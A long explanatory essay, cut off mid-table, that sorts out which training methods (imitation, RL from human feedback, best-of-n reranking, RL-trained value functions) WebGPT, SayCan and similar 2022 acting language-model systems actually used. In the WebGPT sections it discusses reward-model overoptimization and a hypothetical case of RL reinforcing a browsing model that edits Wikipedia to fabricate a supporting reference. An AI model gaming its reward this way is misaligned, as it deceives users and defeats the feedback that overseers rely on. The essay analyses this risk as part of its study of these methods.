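# What "no reinforcement learning on the language model" meant in the acting systems of 2022

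## Acting systems and the ways to train them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Between late 2021 and the end of 2022, research groups began connecting these models to browsers, robots and software tools, so that a line of text could start a web search or move a robot's arm. Four of the resulting systems are mentioned often. WebGPT (OpenAI, December 2021) answers questions by browsing the web. SayCan (Google, April 2022) plans errands for a kitchen robot. MRKL (AI21 Labs, May 2022) passes questions to modules such as a calculator or a database. ReAct (Princeton and Google, October 2022) alternates written reasoning with actions such as Wikipedia lookups. People often say that these systems worked without reinforcement learning (RL) on the language model. In RL, a system tries things, and training makes whatever earned a high score more likely.

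Published descriptions disagree on whether that is right. Pternea, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree*, class SayCan with systems that combine a language model and an RL agent in one planner. *Sub-goal Distillation* (2024), a paper on small language agents, counts SayCan and ReAct among the systems that "rely only on prompting", meaning that their builders steer a model through the text they give it. But a few lines later, its description of SayCan includes a value-based re-ranking step. *SwiftSage* (2023) also classes both as prompting techniques, while noting that SayCan needs a value function, a learned estimate of how well things will go. The version of SayCan that *SwiftSage* tests in a simulated science environment ranks actions by sentence similarity instead, so the "SayCan" in its results is rather different from the robot planner.

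Papers tend to label WebGPT as RL. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) write in *ReAct* that WebGPT uses "imitation and reinforcement learning instead of prompting", and the survey *Augmented Language Models* (2023) cites it as a case of supervised training followed by RL from human feedback. MRKL fits neither label well, since Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022) describe in *MRKL Systems* a router that has to learn what to pass to each module. Most of these descriptions are defensible, but they use the same few words to answer different questions.

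The labels mattered because AI researchers had long associated agents with RL. *The Second Half*, a 2025 essay by Yao, ReAct's first author, recounts OpenAI's original plan to turn the internet and the computer into game-like environments and solve them with RL. That approach did well on the video game Dota and on robotic hands, but it never came close to solving web navigation. According to the essay, it lacked the general knowledge that a model picks up from reading text. Yao's 2024 dissertation, *Language Agents*, presents agents built on language models as a departure from "extensive rule design or learning", and Yao's slides of the same title say the older learned agents took millions of training iterations run by RL experts. If a text predictor could act without such training, it was no longer obvious whether it was a tool that somebody had set up to act or an agent in the older sense,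 and some people drew conclusions about safety from the answer.

### How text becomes an action

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole text $W$ is the product of these steps:

$$p(W) = \prod_j p(w_j \mid w_{<j})$$

A program writes by drawing one token from the distribution, appending it to the text and running the network again. The network's weights are the numbers inside it that determine these probabilities. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion weights. A checkpoint is one saved version of the weights, with its own training history.

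A language model can only emit tokens, as Lambert writes in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, so it cannot act on the world by itself. A surrounding program, the orchestrator, reads those tokens, executes any request it finds in them and adds the result to the text that the model sees next. An acting system is a program of this kind, which carries out a language model's output as an action and can feed the result back.

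In *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), for example, a language model answers questions using a text-only browser. One test question was about why certain words came to count as "bad". The program first writes a summary of the current state, which contains the question, the text of the page at the cursor and a little other information. The model continues with a command, perhaps a search for "why are some words bad". The program sends the query to the Bing search engine and writes a new summary that contains the results page. The model's next command might follow a link, and the one after that might quote a sentence. If the sentence occurs on the page, the program stores it as a reference. When the model issues the command to end browsing, the program gives it the question and the stored quotations, and the model writes an answer. The answer printed in the paper for this question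 draws on five quotations from three web pages. Text that matches no command has no effect, but it still uses up one of the allotted actions.

Yao and colleagues write the same loop in symbols. At step $t$ the system receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$ according to a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, where the context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ contains every observation and action so far. WebGPT instead starts each step from a fresh context, so the model's only information about earlier steps is the summary.

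This notation comes from RL, which accounts for some of the confusion. A policy is anything that maps a situation to a choice of action. A hand-written rule and a prompted language model are both policies, and the formula is the same however the policy was made. "Reinforcement learning" names both a kind of problem (observations, actions, something to maximize) and a family of methods for solving it. When Nakano and colleagues place WebGPT among work that treats web browsing as an RL problem, they are describing the task, which can be approached by training on rewards, by imitation or by writing a prompt.

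A model can also select an action without generating free text. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), the SayCan paper, starts from a fixed list of robot skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". The program uses the model to calculate how probable each description is as the next step of the plan. This keeps the model from suggesting a vacuum cleaner to a robot that can't use one.

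### What each kind of training changes

Pretraining, the first stage, adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to whichever token actually came next, over a very large body of text. Formally, it minimizes $-\sum_j \log p_\theta(w_j \mid w_{<j})$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. This gives the model its language and most of its general knowledge, but doesn't train it for any particular task. Nakano and colleagues point out that a model fresh from pretraining could not operate WebGPT's browser, because it hasn't learned the format of valid commands.

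Behavior cloning uses the same arithmetic on different data. People perform the task while a program records each situation $c_t$ and the action $a_t$ they took in it. Training then changes the model's weights to make the recorded actions more probable, minimizing $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)$. "Imitation learning" and "supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations" usually mean the same thing. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) also calls pretraining behavior cloning, because it copies web text. That is mathematically fair, but it blurs a useful distinction, because the people who wrote that text were not demonstrating how to use a browser.

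RL also changes the weights of a policy, but the data are the policy's own attempts. The quantity to maximize is the expected reward over a whole run $\tau$:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $R$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The part to look at is the subscript $\tau \sim \pi_\theta$: the runs come from the policy under training, whereas in behavior cloning they come from somebody else. RL can therefore strengthen behavior that no one ever demonstrated. Nakano and colleagues give an example. A browsing model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia to manufacture a reliable-looking reference, and RL would probably reinforce the trick if the model stumbled on it, even though no human demonstrator had done it. (Their browser did not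 offer forms.)

The reward can come from a few lines of code. *Augmented Language Models* describes a simulated shop in which the reward measures how well the text description of the purchased item matches the shopping instruction. The reward can also come from people, usually through a reward model, a separate network that learns from human comparisons to give an output a single score. In the WebGPT paper, the difference between two scores, passed through the logistic function, is the predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer to the second. A gap of one point corresponds to about 73%. Training a reward model does not change the policy, so the scores affect behavior only once somebody uses them.

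One use is RL. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models by first using supervised training on demonstrations, then training a reward model on human rankings, and finally applying RL against that reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO). RL against a reward model built from human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in the narrow sense. Some writers use the term for nearly any training that involves human ratings. InstructGPT is also an example of instruction tuning, which is further training that makes a model follow instructions, by supervised learning, RL or both.

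The other use needs no further training. In best-of-n selection, which the WebGPT paper calls rejection sampling, the program samples $n$ outputs, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged but takes more computation at run time.

RL can train a language model without training it to act. Zhang and colleagues describe preference-based training as a degenerate case with a horizon of one, where the episode ends after the model gives a single response to a prompt. Agentic RL, as they call it, spreads the reward over many steps in an environment that changes in response to the model's actions. Developers now do this on a very large scale. Lambert reports that the training of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, used more than 51 million sandboxes, which are isolated environments for an agent to work in.

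A value function estimates how much reward is still to come from a given situation. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discounting, this is the probability of success. Ahn and colleagues interpret it this way for robot skills, as the probability that the robot will succeed if asked to perform a skill now. A common way to learn these estimates is to move the value of each state toward the value of the state that followed, so that eventual success raises the values of earlier states. A reward model like WebGPT's scores a finished answer, whereas a value function predicts future reward. Using either one alongside a language model doesn't alter the language model, though it can change which of the model's proposals are carried out.

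The remaining methods don't change the model's weights. Prompting means steering a model with the text it is given, often including a few worked examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted into its input, and allowed no weight updates. They call the effect "in-context learning", a term that can make it harder to tell what was trained. They leave open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognizes one it met in pretraining. Either way, *Augmented Language Models* observes, an ability that depends on a prompt disappears when the prompt is removed. An even more confusing term is "verbal reinforcement learning", which Zhang and colleagues note some researchers use for systems that criticize their own answers in text and try again, without any gradient updates.

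A language model is frozen when a system's builders use it without changing its weights. The term covers only what happens after they choose the checkpoint. A system with a frozen model can still involve training. For example, gradient descent can use a training set to find a soft prompt, a short run of input vectors that the program places before the text, while the model's weights stay fixed.

### Five questions

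With these terms in hand, "no RL on the language model" comes apart into at least five separate questions.

1. *Did anyone change the language model's weights for the acting task?* If not, the builders took a checkpoint as they found it and did everything from outside, with prompts, ordinary code or other models.

2. *If the weights changed, was it by imitation or by reward?* Behavior cloning changes every bit as much of the model as RL can, and it involves no reward. "No RL" is thus a much weaker claim than "no training", and it is easy to slide from one to the other. A project can also train several checkpoints in different ways, in which case the answer belongs to a particular checkpoint rather than to the name on the paper.

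3. *Did RL train some other part of the system?* Zhang and colleagues separate RL as an external guide to planning, where it trains an auxiliary function and leaves the language model alone, from RL as an internal driver, where it trains the language model itself. For a system with only an external guide, "no RL on the language model" is true and "no RL" is false.

4. *Does a learned reward or value choose among outputs at run time?* This can happen without any RL, because a reward model can come entirely from supervised learning on comparisons and then pick the best of many samples. The reverse also happens: an RL algorithm may use a value function during training and have no need of it afterwards. Under run-time selection, the policy has learned nothing from the reward, yet the reward still decides which output anyone sees.

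5. *How had the checkpoint been trained before anyone made it act?* Two models can share an architecture and a size and still behave very differently. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers preferred the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 71% of the time, even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt to help it follow instructions. Prompting one is therefore a different experiment from prompting the other. Surveys can hide this. Pternea and colleagues leave a model's original RLHF out of their classification because they regard it as "an essential component of any Large Language Model". It was no part of the GPT-3 that Brown and colleagues described in 2020, so for the systems of 2022 one has to check which checkpoint the builders used.

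## WebGPT: imitation, reinforcement learning and selection by reward

Of the four systems, WebGPT is the easiest to mislabel, because OpenAI trained several kinds of model for it. Nakano and colleagues started with GPT-3 models of three sizes (760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion weights). They trained each by behaviour cloning, used RL to train the cloned models further, and also tried using a reward model to pick the best of many answers. Whether WebGPT used RL therefore depends on which combination of methods produced the result in question.

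### The browser and the demonstrations

Besides searching, following links and quoting, the model can find text on the page, scroll up or down, return to the top or go back a page. It can also flag the question as nonsense or controversial, which ends browsing without an answer. The program also ends browsing after a maximum number of actions (100 in the evaluations) or once the quotations reach a maximum total length.

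Nakano and colleagues designed the task so that people could do it too. GPT-3 didn't know the command format, so they needed examples of people using the browser. Contractors recorded about 6,000 demonstrations in a graphical interface that showed them essentially the same information the model would get. About 92% of the questions came from ELI5, a dataset drawn from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. A demonstration took 15 minutes on average, so the whole set took roughly 1,550 hours.

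The demonstrations were first used for behavior cloning, in which the largest model went through them three times. The cloned models kept improving as the number of demonstrations grew, with each doubling adding about 0.13 points to the reward-model score. A paragraph is enough to describe the dozen commands, so the models must have been learning more than the format. Presumably they also learned what a sensible query looks like, which passages are worth quoting and when to stop reading.

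Cloning alone produced a model that could browse usefully. Nakano and colleagues tested the 175-billion-parameter cloned model on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, without a reward model choosing among its attempts. A separate copy of GPT-3, lightly fine-tuned, extracted a short answer from the cloned model's output. Together they answered 69.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 58.7% for GPT-3 with the same fine-tuning but without that output.

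### The reward model and the RL objective

Imitation doesn't directly optimize answer quality, and Nakano and colleagues thought it was unlikely to lead far beyond human performance. They therefore collected about 21,500 comparisons. For each one, a contractor read two model-written answers to the same question, with their references, and judged which was more useful overall. This took about ten minutes because contractors also assessed how trustworthy the sources were and how well they supported each claim. Training used only the final verdict (better, worse or equal). Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the reward model's training labels were fairly noisy.

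To build the reward model, the researchers removed the last layer of the cloned model and trained the network to output a single number. If people preferred answer $a^+$ to answer $a^-$ for a question $q$, training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(q, a^+) - r_\phi(q, a^-)\big)$$

where $r_\phi$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A tie counts as half a win for each side. About 16,000 comparisons went into training and the rest into evaluation. The input to the reward model consists of the question, the finished answer and its references, with no record of the browsing. A clever search can therefore raise the score only by leading to better references or a better answer.

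The RL stage starts from the cloned model and has it answer new questions. One episode $\tau$ is a complete run, from the question to the finished answer, and its total reward is

$$R(\tau) = r_\phi(q, a) - \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(w_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{BC}}(w_t \mid c_t)}$$

The first term is the reward model's score, which is given once, at the end, so individual searches and clicks are not scored separately.

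The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the cloned model. For each token $w_t$ that the model writes, the penalty takes the logarithm of the ratio between the token's probability under the current policy $\pi_\theta$ and its probability under the cloned model $\pi_{\text{BC}}$, and multiplies it by a coefficient $\beta$, which was 0.02 in WebGPT. A token that has become twice as probable as it was under the cloned model therefore adds $0.02 \times \ln 2$, or about 0.014 points, to the penalty. Averaged over many episodes, the sum of the log ratios is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when the two are identical, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

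The penalty is there because a reward model only roughly approximates human judgment. It was trained on certain kinds of answers, and a policy that moves far from them may produce text that scores well but that people dislike, which researchers call overoptimization. WebGPT's penalty was fairly small. The RL run for the largest model stopped at a divergence of about 12 nats per episode, where the penalty was only 0.24 points. A reward difference of that size between two answers corresponds to a preference of 56% to 44%. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that stopping the run early also helped limit overoptimization.

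PPO turns these rewards into changes to the weights. The advantage $A_t$ is the amount by which a step turned out better or worse than a value function predicted. PPO then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(w_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(w_t \mid c_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced the current batch of episodes. A positive advantage pushes the token's probability up and a negative one pushes it down. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, as in WebGPT, there is nothing to gain from moving a probability by more than 20% in the favored direction before the program collects new episodes. The KL penalty ties the policy to the cloned model throughout training, whereas the clipping only limits the size of each round of updates. WebGPT's value function was a separate network,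 and it had no job once training was over.

In the RL stage, Nakano and colleagues followed each full episode with 15 more in which the model only wrote an answer, using the references it had just collected, so 15 out of every 16 episodes involved no browsing. They did this because writing accounted for slightly more of the variation in score than browsing did, over far fewer steps. Adding these episodes roughly doubled the sample efficiency. Even for the RL models, then, it is a bit misleading to say that RL taught WebGPT to use a browser. They had learned that from the demonstrations, and a good part of the RL practice went into composing answers.

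### Which models OpenAI evaluated

The last method was best-of-n selection, with 4, 16 or 64 attempts at each question. The model browsed separately in each attempt, so it might visit many different websites over 64 attempts.

With 175-billion-parameter models, people preferred the RL model's answers to the cloned model's 58% of the time. They preferred the best of 64 answers from the cloned model to a single answer from it 68% of the time. Combining RL with best-of-n selection was hardly better than best-of-n selection alone.

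Nakano and colleagues suggested several reasons why best-of-n might have done better than RL, even though both used the same reward model. Making many attempts uses more computation. The web is also unpredictable, and best-of-n selects an answer only after seeing what each search turned up. The reward model had learned mostly from answers by cloned models and best-of-n selection, which may have made it harder for selection to exploit than for RL. Finally, RL needs careful tuning, unlike selection. The benefit of combining the two could be limited because both optimize the same imperfect reward model, and RL makes a policy's outputs less varied, which leaves less to choose from among 64 samples.

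Best-of-64 uses about 64 times as much computation per question as a single answer from the RL model, so its 68% and RL's 58% are not a comparison on equal terms. Nakano and colleagues do credit RL with some benefit when less computation is available for each question. They also report that much of the gap they first saw between RL and cloning disappeared once they had tuned the cloned model properly. That tuning included using reward-model scores to choose the number of passes through the demonstrations, so the reward model helped determine which version of the cloned model was kept, even though the weights came entirely from imitation.

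RL can still help when a reward model chooses the answers, though the results for DeepMind's GopherCite, which backs its answers with verbatim quotations, were mixed. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) measured how often raters found an answer both plausible and supported by its quotation. On factual questions from the NaturalQuestions dataset, RL raised the figure for single answers from 50% to 61%. When the reward model chose the best of 64 answers, however, the supervised model reached 80% and the RL model 75%. On ELI5, the source of most of WebGPT's questions, the RL model did better at every number of samples they tried, and its best result was 67%, against 58% for the supervised model. The test sets had only 115 and 121 questions, so the margins of error are wide. Menick and colleagues suspect that RL had reduced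 the variety of the answers, and that it helped more on ELI5 because their RL stage used more questions of that kind.

Nakano and colleagues left RL out of their main evaluation "for simplicity", since it added so little to selection. The three models they call WebGPT in that evaluation are cloned models whose weights RL had not changed: one with 760 million weights and best-of-4 selection, one with 13 billion and best-of-16, and one with 175 billion and best-of-64.

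All the headline results come from these models. People preferred the largest model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. In a separate test, new contractors, given much shorter instructions and shown no citations, preferred its answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. Nakano and colleagues take the 56% as a sign that human feedback, applied here through selection, was essential, because a model that only imitates its demonstrators shouldn't be expected to beat them. They add that imitation alone might still do so by averaging out the demonstrators' lapses.

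Later papers mostly missed this, although the WebGPT abstract is clear about it. Yao and colleagues contrast WebGPT with prompting in their account of baselines, and write in their related-work section that it relies on "expensive human feedback for reinforcement learning". Menick and colleagues say that WebGPT uses RL from human preferences to train its question-answering models, though elsewhere they also mention its reranking. These statements are true of part of the project, since OpenAI trained RL models at all three sizes. The feedback was also expensive, since the comparisons took about 3,600 hours in total at ten minutes each. But the model behind the 56% and the 69% used that feedback to choose among the outputs of a cloned policy. The contrast between ReAct and the WebGPT that people remember is therefore between prompting and imitation plus selection.

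### Is best-of-n selection a form of RL?

One could object that this is a technicality. The user sees the answer that the reward model scores highest, so the system as a whole optimizes the same reward that PPO would have optimized. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the OpenAI paper whose recipe WebGPT followed, comes close to this view when it describes best-of-n as "effectively a mildly optimized policy requiring no training". *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) also treats the procedure as a new policy, and evaluates it by the same trade-off as RL, between how much reward it gains and how far it drifts from the original model.

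It is possible to calculate how mild the optimization is. Suppose we rank all the answers that the cloned model might give to a question by reward, and let $u$ be an answer's percentile in that ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a single sample, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ samples it has the density $n u^{n-1}$, which piles up near 1. The KL divergence between the two distributions is

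$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With $n = 64$ this gives $4.16 - 0.98$, or about 3.2 nats. For the smaller WebGPT models, with 16 and 4 samples, it gives about 1.8 and 0.6 nats.

The calculation assumes that the same answer practically never comes up twice. Beirami and colleagues show that in general the formula is only an upper bound. If a model can give just two answers, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. They also prove that the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely answer. For $n = 64$ that is about $8{,}000\,\delta$. WebGPT's answers are whole paragraphs written after a long browsing session. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error is below 0.01 nats, so 3.2 is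 probably very close.

The RL run reached 12 nats, compared with 3.2 for selection. Reaching 12 nats by selection would take about 440,000 samples per question. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a similar example, about 60,000 samples for 10 nats, and concludes that best-of-n suits only a small amount of optimization. However, the gap doesn't mean that WebGPT's RL model was nearly four times as optimized. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) warns against comparing methods by KL, because a policy can drift in directions unrelated to the reward. In its experiments, RL used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain. WebGPT's RL model also moved further than selection did, and people liked its answers less.

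Selection also shares RL's main weakness, so a system can over-optimize a reward without any RL. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimized against the smaller models by RL and by best-of-n. With both methods, the score from the large model rose at first and later fell, while the score from the small model kept rising. Because the judge was a neural network, the exact curves may not carry over to people.

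WebGPT's own results suggest a gap between reward and human preference. If the reward model is the judge, the best of 64 answers should beat a fresh single answer about 98% of the time, since Beirami and colleagues' upper limit on the win rate for the best of $n$ answers is $n/(n+1)$. Human judges preferred the best-of-64 answer 68% of the time. The difference probably comes partly from disagreement among the contractors and partly from errors in the reward model.

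But best-of-64 differs from RL in two ways. First, it leaves the cloned policy unchanged, so its performance stays the same however many questions it answers. Second, it needs the reward model for every question, whereas the effect of RL remains in the weights after the reward model is removed.

The other difference is that best-of-n limits how much more likely selection can make an answer. If $F$ is the probability that a random sample scores no higher than a given answer, and $F^-$ the probability that it scores strictly lower, Beirami and colleagues give the answer's probability under best-of-n as $F^n - (F^-)^n$. This is at most $n(F - F^-)$, which is $n$ times the original probability, so best-of-64 can make an answer at most 64 times as likely. Something that the cloned model does once in a million runs, such as the faked Wikipedia reference that Nakano and colleagues worried about,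 would still appear in fewer than one in 15,000 of the answers that users see. PPO has no such limit, because each round of training starts from the policy that the last round produced, and the gains compound.

This ceiling applies to the chosen answers, not to the actions taken to produce them. All 64 runs carry out their actions before the reward model scores any answer. This made little difference for WebGPT, whose actions were searches and clicks. In a system whose actions have lasting effects, selecting among finished runs would come too late to prevent those effects.

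Best-of-n optimizes by reward, but it isn't reinforcement learning, because it doesn't train a policy. It is correct to say that WebGPT's main models involved no RL on the language model, as long as one adds that a reward model trained on human preferences chose every answer. The distinction is less clear once someone fine-tunes the model on the winning samples.

### How four similar systems learned to search

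Four other systems of 2022 combined a language model with a search engine, and their builders trained them in different ways. GopherCite went through supervised fine-tuning, RL and reranking by a reward model. RL shaped how it reads and quotes, but it never learned to search, because the program forwards the user's question to Google. DeepMind's later system, Sparrow, did learn to search by RL. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, treated each search query as its own RL episode, scored by a model of human preferences. When Sparrow replies, reward models also choose among eight candidates, four with search results and four without. Google's chatbot LaMDA learned by imitation. *LaMDA* (2022) describes how crowdworkers looked up doubtful claims with a search system, a calculator and a translator, then rewrote the chatbot's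 statements to fit what they found. Supervised training on 40,000 such dialogue turns taught the model to send its own queries. LaMDA also learned to rate candidate replies, and the program uses these ratings to discard unsafe ones and rank the rest. Meta's BlenderBot 3 also learned by supervised training. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, trained one model to decide whether to search and to write the query, using queries that people had written during conversations. The released version also learned, without RL, from people's corrections to individual steps, such as a better query.

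Yao and colleagues group BlenderBot with Sparrow as systems that need costly datasets and human feedback to learn a policy. That is fair about cost, but BlenderBot learned to search by imitation, while Sparrow learned by RL, which makes it an example of an acting language model from 2022 that was trained with RL. In WebGPT, selection had made RL look dispensable, but Sparrow's best test results came from using RL and reranking together, both for how often people preferred its replies and for how rarely they could get it to break its rules.

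## SayCan: a frozen language model beside value functions trained by RL

SayCan keeps its language model frozen and uses RL to train a separate network, which takes in a robot's camera image and estimates what the robot could do from where it stands. By contrast, WebGPT used a reward model to choose among finished answers, and Sparrow used reward models to train the language model itself. How much RL contributed to SayCan is less clear, and most of the evidence is in the appendices of Ahn and colleagues' paper.

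According to *Towards Helpful Robots* (Ichter and Hausman, 2022), robots of the time could execute only very short, hard-coded commands such as "Pick up an apple". A request like "I spilled my drink, can you help?" must first be broken into a series of such commands. A language model can write a sensible series, but it can't see the robot's surroundings, and its training text didn't describe what this particular robot could do.

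### How SayCan picks the next step

To choose a step from its fixed list of skills, the program does the following:

1. It gives the language model the user's request and the steps chosen so far, and calculates how probable each description is as the next step.
2. It gives each skill an affordance, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely the skill is to succeed right now. (Psychologists use the word for what a situation allows someone to do.)
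3. It multiplies the two numbers for every skill, and the robot carries out the skill with the highest product.
4. It adds that skill's description to the plan and starts again, until the winning option is "done".

In symbols, the chosen skill is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)\; p(\ell_\pi \mid i)$$

where $\Pi$ is the list of skills, $\ell_\pi$ is a skill's description, $i$ is the request with the plan so far, $s$ is the current state of the robot and its surroundings, and $c_\pi$ is the event that the skill succeeds.

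In an example with invented numbers, someone asks for a sponge that is across the room from the robot. The language model gives "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3. With no sponge in view, picking one up has an affordance of 0.1, while finding one has 0.9. Multiplying each probability by its affordance gives 0.05 for picking up and 0.27 for finding, so the robot goes to find the sponge, even though "pick up the sponge" had the higher language score. Once the robot reaches the sponge, the program scores the whole list of skills again, and "pick up the sponge" can now have the highest product.

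Ahn and colleagues justify the multiplication by assuming that a skill that fails makes no progress on the request, and that a skill that succeeds makes progress with the probability the language model gave its description. The second assumption is somewhat questionable, because that probability measures how likely the words are to come next, which depends on the wording as well as on how useful the step is. They found that misspellings, or "a" where "an" belongs, could cause problems.

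An affordance can lower a skill's language score but never raise it, so a skill to which the language model assigns a very low probability will win only if its rivals are close to impossible. Affordances are applied before the robot moves, whereas WebGPT's best-of-64 selection compared runs that had already happened. They measure only feasibility, so a skill that is easy to perform but a bad idea gets a high affordance, and only the language score can keep the robot from choosing it.

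The language model receives neither the camera image nor the affordances, which affect its input only through the text of the selected skills. The program adds each selected skill to the plan whether or not the robot managed to perform it, so after a failed grasp the text still lists the grasp as a completed step.

Only the prompt adapts the language model to the job. It contains 17 short example dialogues between a person and the robot. Ahn and colleagues tested the prompt on 50 instructions in a text-only simulator. Without any examples, 52% of the plans contained the right steps, but only 10% also ended with "done" when they should. With all 17 examples, both figures were 88%, so the examples helped in good part by showing the model when to stop. The basic system handled requests such as "bring me a snack that isn't an apple" badly, but it could handle some of them when the prompt had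 the model write a short explanation of the request before the scoring began.

### What RL trained and what imitation trained

The value functions came from temporal-difference learning, the RL method of moving each estimate toward the one that follows it, with a reward of 1 for a successful attempt at a skill and 0 for a failed one. A network $Q_\theta(s, a, \ell)$ estimates the chance of eventual success if the robot makes the movement $a$ in state $s$ while attempting the skill described by $\ell$. For every recorded movement, which leads to a new state $s'$, training computes a target:

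$$y = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a^* \sim \pi}\big[Q_\theta(s', a^*, \ell)\big]$$

In words, the target is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the state that followed. After the last movement no state follows, so $y$ is simply 1 or 0. Before that, the reward is zero and the target is the network's own estimate one step later. Suppose the network gives a movement toward a can a 0.6 chance of success, and the state it leads to gets 0.8. Ignoring the discount, training then pushes the 0.6 up toward 0.8. Because the estimates lie between 0 and 1, Ahn and colleagues used a log loss, which in its standard form is

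$$L(\theta) = -\,y \ln Q_\theta(s,a,\ell) - (1-y)\ln\big(1 - Q_\theta(s,a,\ell)\big)$$

All of this took place in a simulator, with another neural network editing the simulated camera images to look real. The first successes came from simulated demonstrations, because a robot that never succeeds never receives a reward of 1. The RL policy then improved through its own attempts. Training took about 100 hours on 16 of Google's TPU v3 chips, with another 3,000 processors running the simulated episodes and 3,000 more computing the targets.

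This training also yields a policy that can move the arm, but behavior cloning produced a better one. Over 11 months, operators used virtual-reality controllers to record 68,000 demonstrations on 10 robots. The robots also ran 276,000 episodes on their own under earlier learned policies, and Ahn and colleagues added 12,000 successful ones to the demonstrations. The robots' own attempts therefore made up 15% of the examples to imitate, and selecting them by success worked somewhat like a reward. Raters also removed episodes in which the robot hit something or disturbed objects unrelated to the skill. The cloning run took about 27 hours on 16 chips.

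According to the appendix, only one family of skills had both a learned policy and a learned value function in the main evaluation, though the body of the paper gives the impression that every skill did. The table shows what Ahn and colleagues used for each family.

| Skill | What moved the robot | Source of the affordance |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | Policy cloned from demonstrations | Value function from RL in simulation, rescaled |
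| Go to a place, find an object | Conventional route planner with known object locations | Formula based on distance |
| Put down an object | Conventional motion planner | Constant, 1 |
| Drawer skills (separate test) | Policy cloned from demonstrations | Hand-written rule: possible if the robot is next to the drawer |
| "Done" | Nothing | Constant, 0.1 |

Another hand-written rule lowers the affordance of a skill that the robot has already completed, such as going to the table it is standing at. The distance formula covers 0 to 100 meters. If the affordance falls evenly over that range, a counter five meters away gets 0.95, and almost everything in a kitchen counts as reachable. In the sponge example, the 0.9 for "find a sponge" would come from a formula, and RL would supply only the 0.1 for "pick up the sponge".

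Even that 0.1 is not quite a probability of success. Ahn and colleagues found that the raw values needed calibration, so they rescaled the range between 0.2 and 0.5 to run from 0 to 1. A raw value of 0.23 becomes 0.1, and anything from 0.5 up becomes 1. They attribute the need for this to artifacts of training and implementation. They don't discuss the fact that the value function learned how often the RL policy succeeds, mostly in simulation, while the robot in the kitchen follows the cloned policy. Since the cloned policy was the better of the two, the raw values may well have been too low. The value function probably does indicate whether there is something to grasp within reach. In the paper's illustration, the values for picking up an energy drink and an apple are high when both are in view, and every "pick up" value is low when the robot is crossing an empty space.

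In the SayCan paper, the sentence "We freeze the language model parameters during training" refers to a sentence encoder, which turns each skill description into a list of numbers that specifies which skill the robot's networks should attempt. Readers can easily mistake it for a statement about PaLM, the 540-billion-weight Google model that did the planning. PaLM took no part in that training, and the program only queried it for probabilities. Those readers are still right to conclude that PaLM was frozen, because no step in the paper changes its weights. Ahn and colleagues leave to future work the question of how the robot's experience might improve the language model.

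### What the kitchen tests show about RL's part

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions, from "let go of the coke can" to requests that take more than ten steps. Three people judged each plan and each performance, and two had to agree for it to count as a success. Most tests took place in a mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills, and some in a real office kitchen.

| Version | Plan correct | Task completed |
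|---|---|---|
| PaLM with affordances, mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| PaLM with affordances, real kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| PaLM scoring the skill list, no affordances | 67% | – |
| PaLM writing freely, each step matched to the nearest skill | 74% | – |
| FLAN with affordances | 70% | 61% |
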